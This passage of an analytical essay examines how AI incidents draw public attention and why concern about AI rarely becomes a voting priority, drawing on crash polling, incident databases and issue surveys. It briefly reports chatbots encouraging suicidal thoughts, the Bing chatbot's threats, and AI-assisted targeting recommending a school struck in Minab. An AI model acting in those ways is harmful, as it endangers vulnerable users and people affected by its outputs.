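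Fear of self-driving cars had been falling before the crash. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that 78% of drivers had been too afraid to ride in one in early 2017. The rise in fear in spring 2018 reversed about two thirds of the improvement since then. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* also mentions a fatal crash in March, the month Herzberg died, involving a Tesla in its semi-autonomous "Autopilot" mode, so polls taken in April could not separate the effects of the two crashes.

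In an earlier Tesla crash, a driver using Autopilot died on 7 May 2016, but the news came out only on 30 June. Fortune (2016) describes two surveys by the consultancy AlixPartners, one in mid-July and one six weeks earlier. Between them, awareness of self-driving technology rose by about 10 percentage points, while interest in it fell by about 3. The first survey took place after the death but before the news, so people were reacting to the reporting or to something else that happened in those six weeks.

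All these surveys were about cars. They show that an incident can quickly change how people feel about one product, but not whether anyone thought more about AI.

#### Automated decisions by public bodies

Over many years, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. A risk-scoring program that used nationality as a factor helped choose which claims officials checked, although strict rules and the officials' own decisions also caused much of the harm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

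The number of victims mattered in the end, since the case brought down a government, which few AI incidents have done. But families had suffered for years before it became a national scandal, and people could follow it as a story about benefits and discrimination without thinking about software.

Some smaller examples involve American police departments. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a Black man in Chicago who spent nearly a year in custody on evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, before prosecutors dropped the case. Detroit police changed their facial recognition rules after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

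#### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site as a target. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic mistake to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed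 a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the targeting platform, but *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei did not know what role it had played. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

Some coverage went further than the evidence. Erfan's newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays the Bloomberg investigation and lists several causes, but its headline names only AI.

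#### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using AI models. Several large organisations temporarily restricted access to their sites because they feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place. No mass attack was known by late that month. The episode was as much a demonstration of ability as an incident, because AI helped find the flaws and did not create them. It involved no AI persona and no known victim, and Cawley found that American searches for "AI" were falling that month.

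### Persona, victim or scale

The size of the harm is a poor guide to how strongly people react. More than 6,000 pedestrians died on American roads in 2018, and one of those deaths was followed by a 20-point swing in opinion about driverless cars. The Minab strike killed over 150 people, but the Annenberg panel shows no comparable turn against AI between its two rounds in the year of the strike. The comparison is imperfect because some people answered the first round after the strike, and the question was about AI in general. To match the polling on driverless cars, pollsters would have needed to ask about military AI just before and just after the strike.

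A persona doesn't seem necessary for an incident to draw attention either. In September 2020, a Twitter user posted two long images, each containing the faces of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, to see which face the site's cropping algorithm would keep. It kept McConnell's both times. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (2024) describes how the post spread and many people ran their own tests, until Twitter announced it would abandon the algorithm. The cropping tool didn't resemble a person, but anyone with an account could try it and post the result, as users later did with ChatGPT.

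In some cases, an incident seems to draw more attention when people can picture the victims or know them personally. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had been circulating fake nude images of their female classmates, apparently made with AI. The police recovered no images, but of the 163 reports Richards and colleagues found of how people responded to incidents in the AI Incident Database, 21 were about this one. Parents organised meetings, the local council acknowledged the problem and British newspapers picked up the story. Incidents with no known developer or user of the system, most of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a recorded response. The researchers suggest that people mobilised partly because there was no company to hold responsible.

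Tay, LaMDA and Sydney became famous without anyone being physically hurt, so an incident doesn't need a victim to draw attention. In these cases, as with the Tempe crash and the cropping tool, people could see at once that the story was about the machine. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) linked the Minab strike to AI targeting within a month, but the detailed accounts came out in September. By then most people probably thought of it as a story about the war. A persona may draw attention to an incident partly because it makes AI's involvement obvious, and a car with nobody steering makes it just as obvious. The cases are too few and too different to show that this explanation is right.

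### What incident databases measure

A larger test would measure whether the more severe of hundreds of incidents got more coverage. Nobody appears to have published one, and the existing databases are not well suited to it.

The number of reports filed under an incident in the AI Incident Database may not reflect how much attention the incident received. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, between 1 and 58 for each. They did not treat these counts as a measure of attention, because a single contributor often files most of the reports on an incident. One contributor described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The database lists 28 reports on Tay and 7 on the Bing chatbot's threats, but it seems unlikely that Tay got four times as much press.

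Severity ratings have a similar problem. *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, from the AI Incident Database, describes how a language model rates each incident's severity based on the harms described in the reports. Forty articles about an incident will usually give more detail about who suffered and how than one short item would. If the incident then gets a higher rating, severity will appear to attract coverage even where the coverage produced the rating.

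The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which searches the news automatically instead of relying on volunteers. According to the OECD, it draws on 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) analyses 3,494 of its entries. The monthly average rose from 12.0 before ChatGPT's release to 95.9 after it, an increase of about eightfold, although the article describes it as 4.6-fold. AI news as a whole had grown about sixfold in the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues followed, so much of the increase in incidents could reflect reporters writing more about AI. According to the monitor's page, incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

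The same article scores the emotional wording of the entries on a scale from −1 to +1. Child safety scored −0.326 and self-driving cars −0.077, while policy and generative AI scored around +0.6. The low score for child safety could mean that stories about harm to children are the most alarming. But strongly positive scores are odd in a catalogue of harm, which suggests that the program was partly measuring the upbeat vocabulary of technology news.

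Some entries involve no harm, because the OECD also records "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,312 hazards among 14,530 entries in the first half of 2026. On 1 December 2026 the monitor logged a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that superintelligent AI could cause a collapse in asset prices. A warning that gets enough press coverage can therefore raise the total on a chart that readers may take for a record of accidents.

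Entries can also represent very different numbers of people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve concerned individuals, and the others were safety tests or broader accounts, including one based on OpenAI's figures about its users. Together the twelve represented an estimated 10,000 to 110,000 cases. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least several thousandfold.

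The kinds of AI incident in the news have changed along with the products people know. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Wider social effects, such as those of predictive policing, had become more prominent by 2019, and ChatGPT and other generative AI took up much of the reporting in 2023. Self-driving cars remained a distinct group throughout.

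### Incidents that never reached the news

Incidents that no journalist covered are mostly missing from these databases. This is a selection problem, since the cases available for study are there partly because of the attention that researchers want to explain.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to an incident database as a funnel with six steps. The harm has to be detected, recognised as a failure of AI, recorded in a form that survives, and reported, and the report then has to be picked up for the database and accepted as relevant. Small differences at each step multiply. If a fatal crash has a 90% chance of passing each step, about 53 in 100 such crashes will reach the database. If a case of biased credit scoring has a 50% chance at each step, fewer than 2 in 100 will. Fatal crashes would then appear about 34 times as common in the database, even if both kinds of incident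 happened equally often.

Incident databases most easily capture cases that are sudden, clearly caused by AI, and reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that subtle persuasion and dependency on chatbots rarely produce an event that anyone can report. It also found no incident told in a child's own words. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases overrepresent incidents involving large, English-speaking companies.

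The problem is worse for comparisons between human-like products and plain systems than for simple counts. In this invented example, the two kinds of product have the same rate of minor harm and the same rate of serious harm.

| Type of incident | Number that happened | Number in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like product, minor harm | 100 | 40 |
| Human-like product, serious harm | 100 | 60 |
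| Plain system, minor harm | 100 | 2 |
| Plain system, serious harm | 100 | 40 |

Half of the incidents were serious, both with human-like products and with plain systems. A researcher who sees only the last column will find 60% for human-like products and 95% for plain systems, and may wrongly conclude that human-like products are safer. The researcher would also need the middle column to see that a minor failure by a human-like product was as likely to make the news as serious harm by a plain system.

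Public attention also changes over time, which distorts trends in reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that more interest in AI leads to more reported incidents, while failures that have become routine get less coverage. It suggests that the growing underreporting is probably the larger effect. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes using Google Trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of attention. That could help with a burst caused by a product launch, but a real wave of injuries would also increase searches, so correcting for searches could hide part of a real increase in risk.

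American regulators require self-driving car companies to report certain crashes, whether or not journalists hear of them. Researchers could take the severity of each crash from those reports and count the articles about it in a general news archive, including crashes that received no coverage. This would show how much coverage of self-driving car crashes depends on the harm done. There is no equivalent public register of chatbot conversations that went wrong.

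## From concern to priority, and how risk is misjudged

The dangers of AI that people have heard about rarely affect what they want from politicians. Two American polls from December 2025 show this gap between concern and priority. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) measured something close to concern, and found that 69% of registered voters agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. Morning Consult conducted the poll for Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies. About ten days earlier, AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, had measured priority by asking adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Only 3% of those who answered named technology, social media or AI.

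### How few people name AI

Each month, Gallup (2026) asks adults an open question about the country's most important problem. The closest category to AI in the results is "advancement of computers/technology". Under 0.5% of adults gave answers in this category in six of the seven months from January to July 2026, and 1% did in April. In July's sample of 1,200, under 0.5% means fewer than about six people. A few extra answers would have been enough to produce April's 1%, even if nothing happened that month to cause it.

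Some worries about AI may be counted under other categories. Someone who expects software to take her job might answer "unemployment", and someone who blames a new data centre for his electricity bill might answer "the cost of living". But no more than 3% of respondents named unemployment in any of those seven months, and 1% did in July, so that category cannot include many people who fear losing their jobs to AI. The cost of living, which 11% named in July, could include more people worried about AI.

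Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine The Argument conducted in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

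These figures also show that voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were at most modestly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% did so without ranking AI, only about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI. That is roughly 7 in 100 of the voters who expected extinction, compared with about 5 in 100 of all other voters. Rounding makes both figures uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 in 100.

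The magazine's headline goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A voter who chooses two issues leaves out many others that matter to her.

### Why polls disagree about AI's importance

AI looks much more important in other polls from 2026. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey in which 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote. That is nearly six times the figure in The Argument's poll and more than 70 times Gallup's for July. The main reason is probably how the pollsters asked the question. People in the October survey could evidently name many issues, since 85% named the economy and 69% health care.

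In July, the news company Puck (2026) used a stricter format, asking voters for their first and second choices from a fixed list. The table compares the results for AI with those for the cost of living to show how much the format alone can change the results.

| Question | AI | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Open: the most important problem (Gallup's, July 2026) | under 0.5%, including all technology | 11% |
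| Open: up to five problems (AP-NORC's, December 2025) | 3%, including technology and social media | about a third |
| List: first choice (Puck's, July 2026) | 2% | 29% |
| List: first or second choice (Puck's, July 2026) | 4% | 45% |
| Many issues allowed (AP-NORC's, October 2026) | 35% | 84% |

Both columns rise as the questions allow more answers, but AI gains proportionally more. The cost of living beat AI by about 15 to 1 as a first choice and by less than 3 to 1 when people could name many issues. It seems that many voters would include AI in a long list of issues but very few would put it first. The polls also differ in date and in whether they cover all adults or only voters, so small differences between rows mean little.

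An invented example shows how one set of opinions can produce such different results. Suppose 100 voters all rank AI third among five issues. Fifty rank the issues in the order rents, health care, AI, crime, parks, and the other 50 rank them health care, crime, AI, rents, parks.

| Format | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Name the most important issue | 0% |
| Choose two issues | 0% |
| Choose between two issues at a time | AI wins half of its pairings |
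| Say whether each issue is important (everyone says yes to their top three) | 100% |

In the paired format, pollsters show people two issues at a time and ask which matters more. AI loses every pairing with health care, wins every one with parks, and splits the votes with rents and crime. The method can detect movement in the middle of the ranking that the other questions miss. If all 100 voters moved AI from third place to fourth, it would lose ground in the pairings, while the first two rows of the table would still show zero. But a politician can't tell from a win in a pairing whether anyone would change their vote over the issue.

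In an open question, people must also remember the issue, whereas a list shows it to them. This may partly explain why 2% of voters chose AI first from Puck's list but it hardly appeared in Gallup's answers. The same applies to larger issues. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just before the November midterm elections, in which 48% of registered voters called the cost of living their top issue. For the top issues, the format affects the percentages more than the order. Napolitan News Service (2025) uses both open questions and lists, and consistently finds economic issues first in each.

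A change in a poll's question format can look like a change in opinion. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* notes that until June 2025 people first rated each issue and then chose among those they had rated equally important. Since then, they have chosen from all the issues at once. The results for AI before and after that change are therefore answers to different questions.

In early 2026, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. It also reported that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, which is the most encouraging figure for people who want AI to become a political issue. But the firm doesn't explain how it ranked the issues or measured the gain, and an issue near the bottom has more room to rise than one near the top. The result is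 still compatible with Gallup's, because AI could have overtaken several minor issues without becoming the most important problem for more than a few people.

Answers to questions about concern also depend on the wording. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% of Americans were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. When it asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% were pessimistic. Campaigners and companies could therefore each quote the result that suits their view of whether the public has rejected AI.

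### What might turn concern into priority

AI has not become a public priority, although agenda-setting research suggests that the enormous growth in news coverage since ChatGPT's release should have made it one by now. This may be partly because much of the coverage is about products and companies, while Gallup asks about problems. People can regularly read about new chatbots without concluding that the government should do something about them.

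Abortion shows how quickly an issue can become a priority when people's circumstances change. According to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), an issue brief on the December poll, only 2% of Americans named abortion or women's rights among the problems for government in 2020. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. By December 2024 the figure was 16%, but a year later it had fallen to 4%. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, also compares AI to abortion. Before the ruling, polls had shown that ending the right was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt the Republicans. Jain expects AI to follow a similar course if the harms people fear become real.

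The comparison is limited because the court's decision took effect at once in many states, and voters knew which party had wanted it. AI may change people's lives gradually, through many employers' decisions, without a single day when everyone notices. The fall to 4% also suggests that priority won in this way may not last.

New products and expert warnings have not produced such a change so far. AI made up a tiny share of the December 2025 answers, even after three years of chatbot launches and two prominent warnings about extinction or superintelligence. The experiments on warnings measured whether people thought AI was dangerous, and The Argument's poll suggests that this belief does little to make AI a priority. However, the Gallup figures end before "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026. The 35% figure from October came after the letter, but it can't be used to tell whether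 the letter had any effect because there is no earlier answer to the same question.

#### Job fears

Fear of losing one's job ought to be a stronger reason to treat AI as a priority, because job loss would affect almost everything else in a person's life. In Gallup's latest survey, 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The question covered technology in general, but AI is the most likely reason for such a large rise.

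People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In Blue Rose's surveys from March 2026, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, and 77% that it would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones appeared. Fewer, 56%, were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year. If the priority people give to AI depends on personal experience, the 56% figure matters more, and even that includes people who are only somewhat worried.

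These fears had not made employment a leading issue by July, when 1% of adults named it in response to Gallup's open question. A worker may think software could replace her one day but see no need for the government to act this year. She may also think the government can't help. In AP-NORC's December poll, only 11% were very or extremely confident that the federal government would make progress on the country's important problems.

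Job fears could gain political weight without appearing in polls as concern about AI. Blue Rose argues that voters experience AI and the cost of living as a single threat, with AI as a new tool in an economy already rigged for the rich. Its figures show that many people have both worries (61% said life had become less affordable over the past year), but not that people connect the two. If they do, a candidate could win votes with a promise about wages and AI while pollsters recorded only an interest in wages.

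#### Votes on data centres

Opposition to data centres has gone further and reached the ballot. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November 2026, and the industry lost almost all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which fits Jones's finding that Americans increasingly mentioned water and electricity when explaining their views of AI.

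In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters considered data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. EconoTimes reports that Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks people's acceptance of AI is tested once it needs a building in a particular place.

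The ballot measures are better evidence than polls that people will act, but weaker evidence that AI itself is a priority. Voting takes little effort, so even someone who ranks AI last among her concerns can vote against a data centre. The places that held votes were also probably those where opponents had already organised. Many voters might have rejected any large building that used as much water and electricity, whether or not it was used for AI.

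Even so, the votes had three features that a launch or a warning usually lacks. People could see the proposed site, expected it to harm them soon, and had a decision to make on a particular day. People who fear for their jobs have so far had no such decision to make, and an extinction warning usually lacks all three features. The contrast suggests that people turn concern into political action more readily when they can identify a local harm and someone asks them to decide, but it can't show which of those conditions matters most.

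#### Parties

An issue can also affect how people vote only if they see a difference between the candidates on it. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on policies to deal with AI. Someone who cares deeply about AI may therefore see no party to vote for on that issue. The cause could also run the other way, since parties have little reason to develop a position on something that few voters call important.

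That may be starting to change. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. This gap could make AI a campaign issue, but part of the gap may have little to do with AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did that autumn, when a Republican was president.

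### Availability and the chatbot as the typical AI

Psychologists have studied for decades why people misjudge danger. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when examples are memorable for another reason.

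In one experiment, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants tried to recall the names, and remembered an average of about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others. Fame made those names easier to remember, so people thought there were more of them.

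Chatbots were the type of AI that most often came to mind first in Pew's February 2026 survey. People know when they have used a chatbot, but a program that scores benefit claims or loan applications works out of sight, and the people it harms may not know that AI was involved. When a pollster asks them about the risks of AI, they may think of invented facts and cheating in exams more readily than a wrongly refused loan.

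A person who names chatbots first may still know that AI does many other things. She misjudges AI if she concludes that chatbots are most of what it is, or that a law about chatbots would deal with most of its risks. Pollsters could test for this by asking respondents which kinds of AI most often influence decisions about people like them, and comparing the answers with records of where companies and governments use AI.

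Blue Rose's surveys may contain a more direct case of availability. While 56% were concerned about losing a job in the family to AI within a year, only 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason, even though that includes AI. Mentioning AI may have given people a vivid example that the general question did not. They rated their concern rather than estimating probabilities, so the answers do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that naming a cause can make a danger feel larger.

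### Dread, unfamiliarity and belief in chatbot feelings

Availability explains why some dangers come to mind, but it explains less well why people find some of them worse than others that kill more people. In *Perception of Risk*, Paul Slovic (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how controllable, new or deadly they were. The ratings clustered into two broad factors, which Slovic called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm.

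Nuclear power scored high on both dread and how unknown its risks seemed. Two groups of ordinary Americans ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely than the lay groups' did. Slovic reported that the more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk.

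Human extinction caused by AI would score near the top on both factors. Slovic's account therefore fits Quinnipiac's finding that 91% of Americans considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. It does not explain why so few of the people who expected extinction ranked AI among their top issues. Participants in the studies rated the hazards researchers gave them, much as respondents do in a poll about concern, and did not have to weigh those hazards against everyday problems such as paying the rent.

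Talking to a chatbot makes AI feel familiar because people already know how to hold a conversation, even though few know how a language model produces an answer. Slovic's second factor would suggest that this familiarity makes AI less frightening, and in the experiments a short session did reduce some fears. It may also lead people to judge the system by the part they recognise and to assume that a system that talks about feelings has them.

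Surveys give very different impressions of how many people believe this.

- In the 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, about a fifth of American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient.
- Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 to 100. Two thirds gave it more than the minimum.
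- Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 838 Americans in 2024 for the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by the end of that year. The median answer was 5%.

The two-thirds figure includes anyone who chose 5 out of 100 because they weren't quite sure, so it doesn't mean that most Americans think ChatGPT is conscious. A person who gave that answer would match the median of 5% in the third survey, and might well have said no in the first. As with priority, the format determines how much a weak opinion shows up in the result.

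Scientists have not agreed on a test for feelings in a machine, so nobody can mark these answers wrong. Treating a chatbot's words as good evidence of feelings is a clearer mistake. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of people describing how they feel, so a chatbot can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Until recently, fluent conversation was a reliable sign of a person, and people find it hard to stop treating it as one.

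Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the belief that chatbots have minds, because Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more experience they attributed to it. Familiarity may therefore make a chatbot seem both less dangerous and more like a person. But believing it has a mind could also increase dread, since a machine with its own wishes would be harder to control. Perceived mind and perceived threat both rose in American surveys between 2021 and 2023, though the surveys can't show that one caused the other.

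### Social amplification and the late arrival of attention

Tversky and Kahneman described individual judgement, and Slovic described how whole groups see different hazards, but neither account explains much about how news of a danger reaches people. Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn and colleagues, including Slovic, addressed this in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They borrowed the idea of a signal from communication theory. An event sends out information, and "stations" such as scientists, reporters, campaigners, officials and groups of friends pass it on. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and makes it stronger or weaker.

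People then respond to the signal they receive, which may differ greatly from a technical assessment of the risk. Their responses can lead to lower sales, lawsuits or new rules, and these effects can spread to other companies and technologies. A minor accident can therefore cost an industry more than a serious one. Stations can also weaken a signal, so that a substantial danger attracts little notice.

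The delay between GPT-3 and ChatGPT fits this account well. Few people could try GPT-3 and pass on what they had seen, but anyone who visited ChatGPT's web page could post a screenshot and so become a station, relaying what they had seen to others. Newspapers then reported on ChatGPT's users as well as the chatbot itself.

The public had no duty to study GPT-3 in 2020, so its inattention then was hardly a misjudgement. People go wrong when they assume that an ability first appeared when it first surprised them. Progress then seems to come in sudden leaps, and quiet periods seem safe. Someone who thought in October 2022 that computers could not write a decent letter would have been wrong about what existing systems could already do. Companies that restrict a capable new system to selected customers can cause the same error again, because few people can tell others about it.

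With hindsight, this account can explain almost any burst of attention as amplification and any silence as the lack of it, a weakness the other two accounts share to a lesser degree. To make a prediction, researchers would have to measure the stations before the public reacted, for example by counting how many people could use a new system and how easily they could share its output. They could then check whether those measurements predicted later attention better than a technical measure of ability did.

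### The case for the public's priorities

There is a good argument that people are right to give AI a low priority, in which case they are not misjudging it. Polls about priority mostly measure what matters to people today. People face rent and medical bills every month, and 61% of Americans told Blue Rose that their lives had become less affordable. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities. Given those pressures, it is reasonable to leave for later a danger that specialists disagree about and that has no known date.

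The AI risks that worry people also tend to be close to their lives. In Tech Oversight's poll, 63% expected AI to expose young people to harmful content, and families have already sued over teenagers' deaths. Voters polled by The Argument opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two most exposed to AI. These voters may be responding sensibly to where jobs are in danger, or they may be showing availability bias, since people have heard most about automation in those industries.

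Slovic would have had some sympathy for this view. He concluded that public attitudes contain "wisdom as well as error", because ordinary people consider things a death count leaves out, such as whether they chose the risk and who benefits. For example, a family might oppose a data centre because their bills would rise while a distant company profits, which is a judgement about fairness as well as danger.

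This reasoning is much stronger for harms that people can observe than for those without precedent. People know what a higher bill feels like, but they can't learn from experience how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is. The reasoning also doesn't explain the 27% in The Argument's poll. People who believed AI would probably kill everyone would have reason to rank it above grocery prices, unless they thought the danger was distant or impossible to prevent. They may also have answered "likely" without much thought, in which case polls exaggerate how many people hold the belief. Asking the same voters when they expected extinction, and whether a government could stop it, would help separate these explanations.

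People can also care about a danger without making it a priority, simply because they expect someone else to handle it. Most airline passengers want strict safety rules, but they leave the work to regulators and hardly ever choose a member of Congress over the issue. Wide support for AI guardrails combined with low priority could reflect the same attitude. That attitude is sensible as long as somebody is doing the work, but elected politicians see little pressure from voters to make sure of it. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of senior congressional staff surveyed in April chose inflation and the cost of living as one of the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, and 6% chose AI or data centres.
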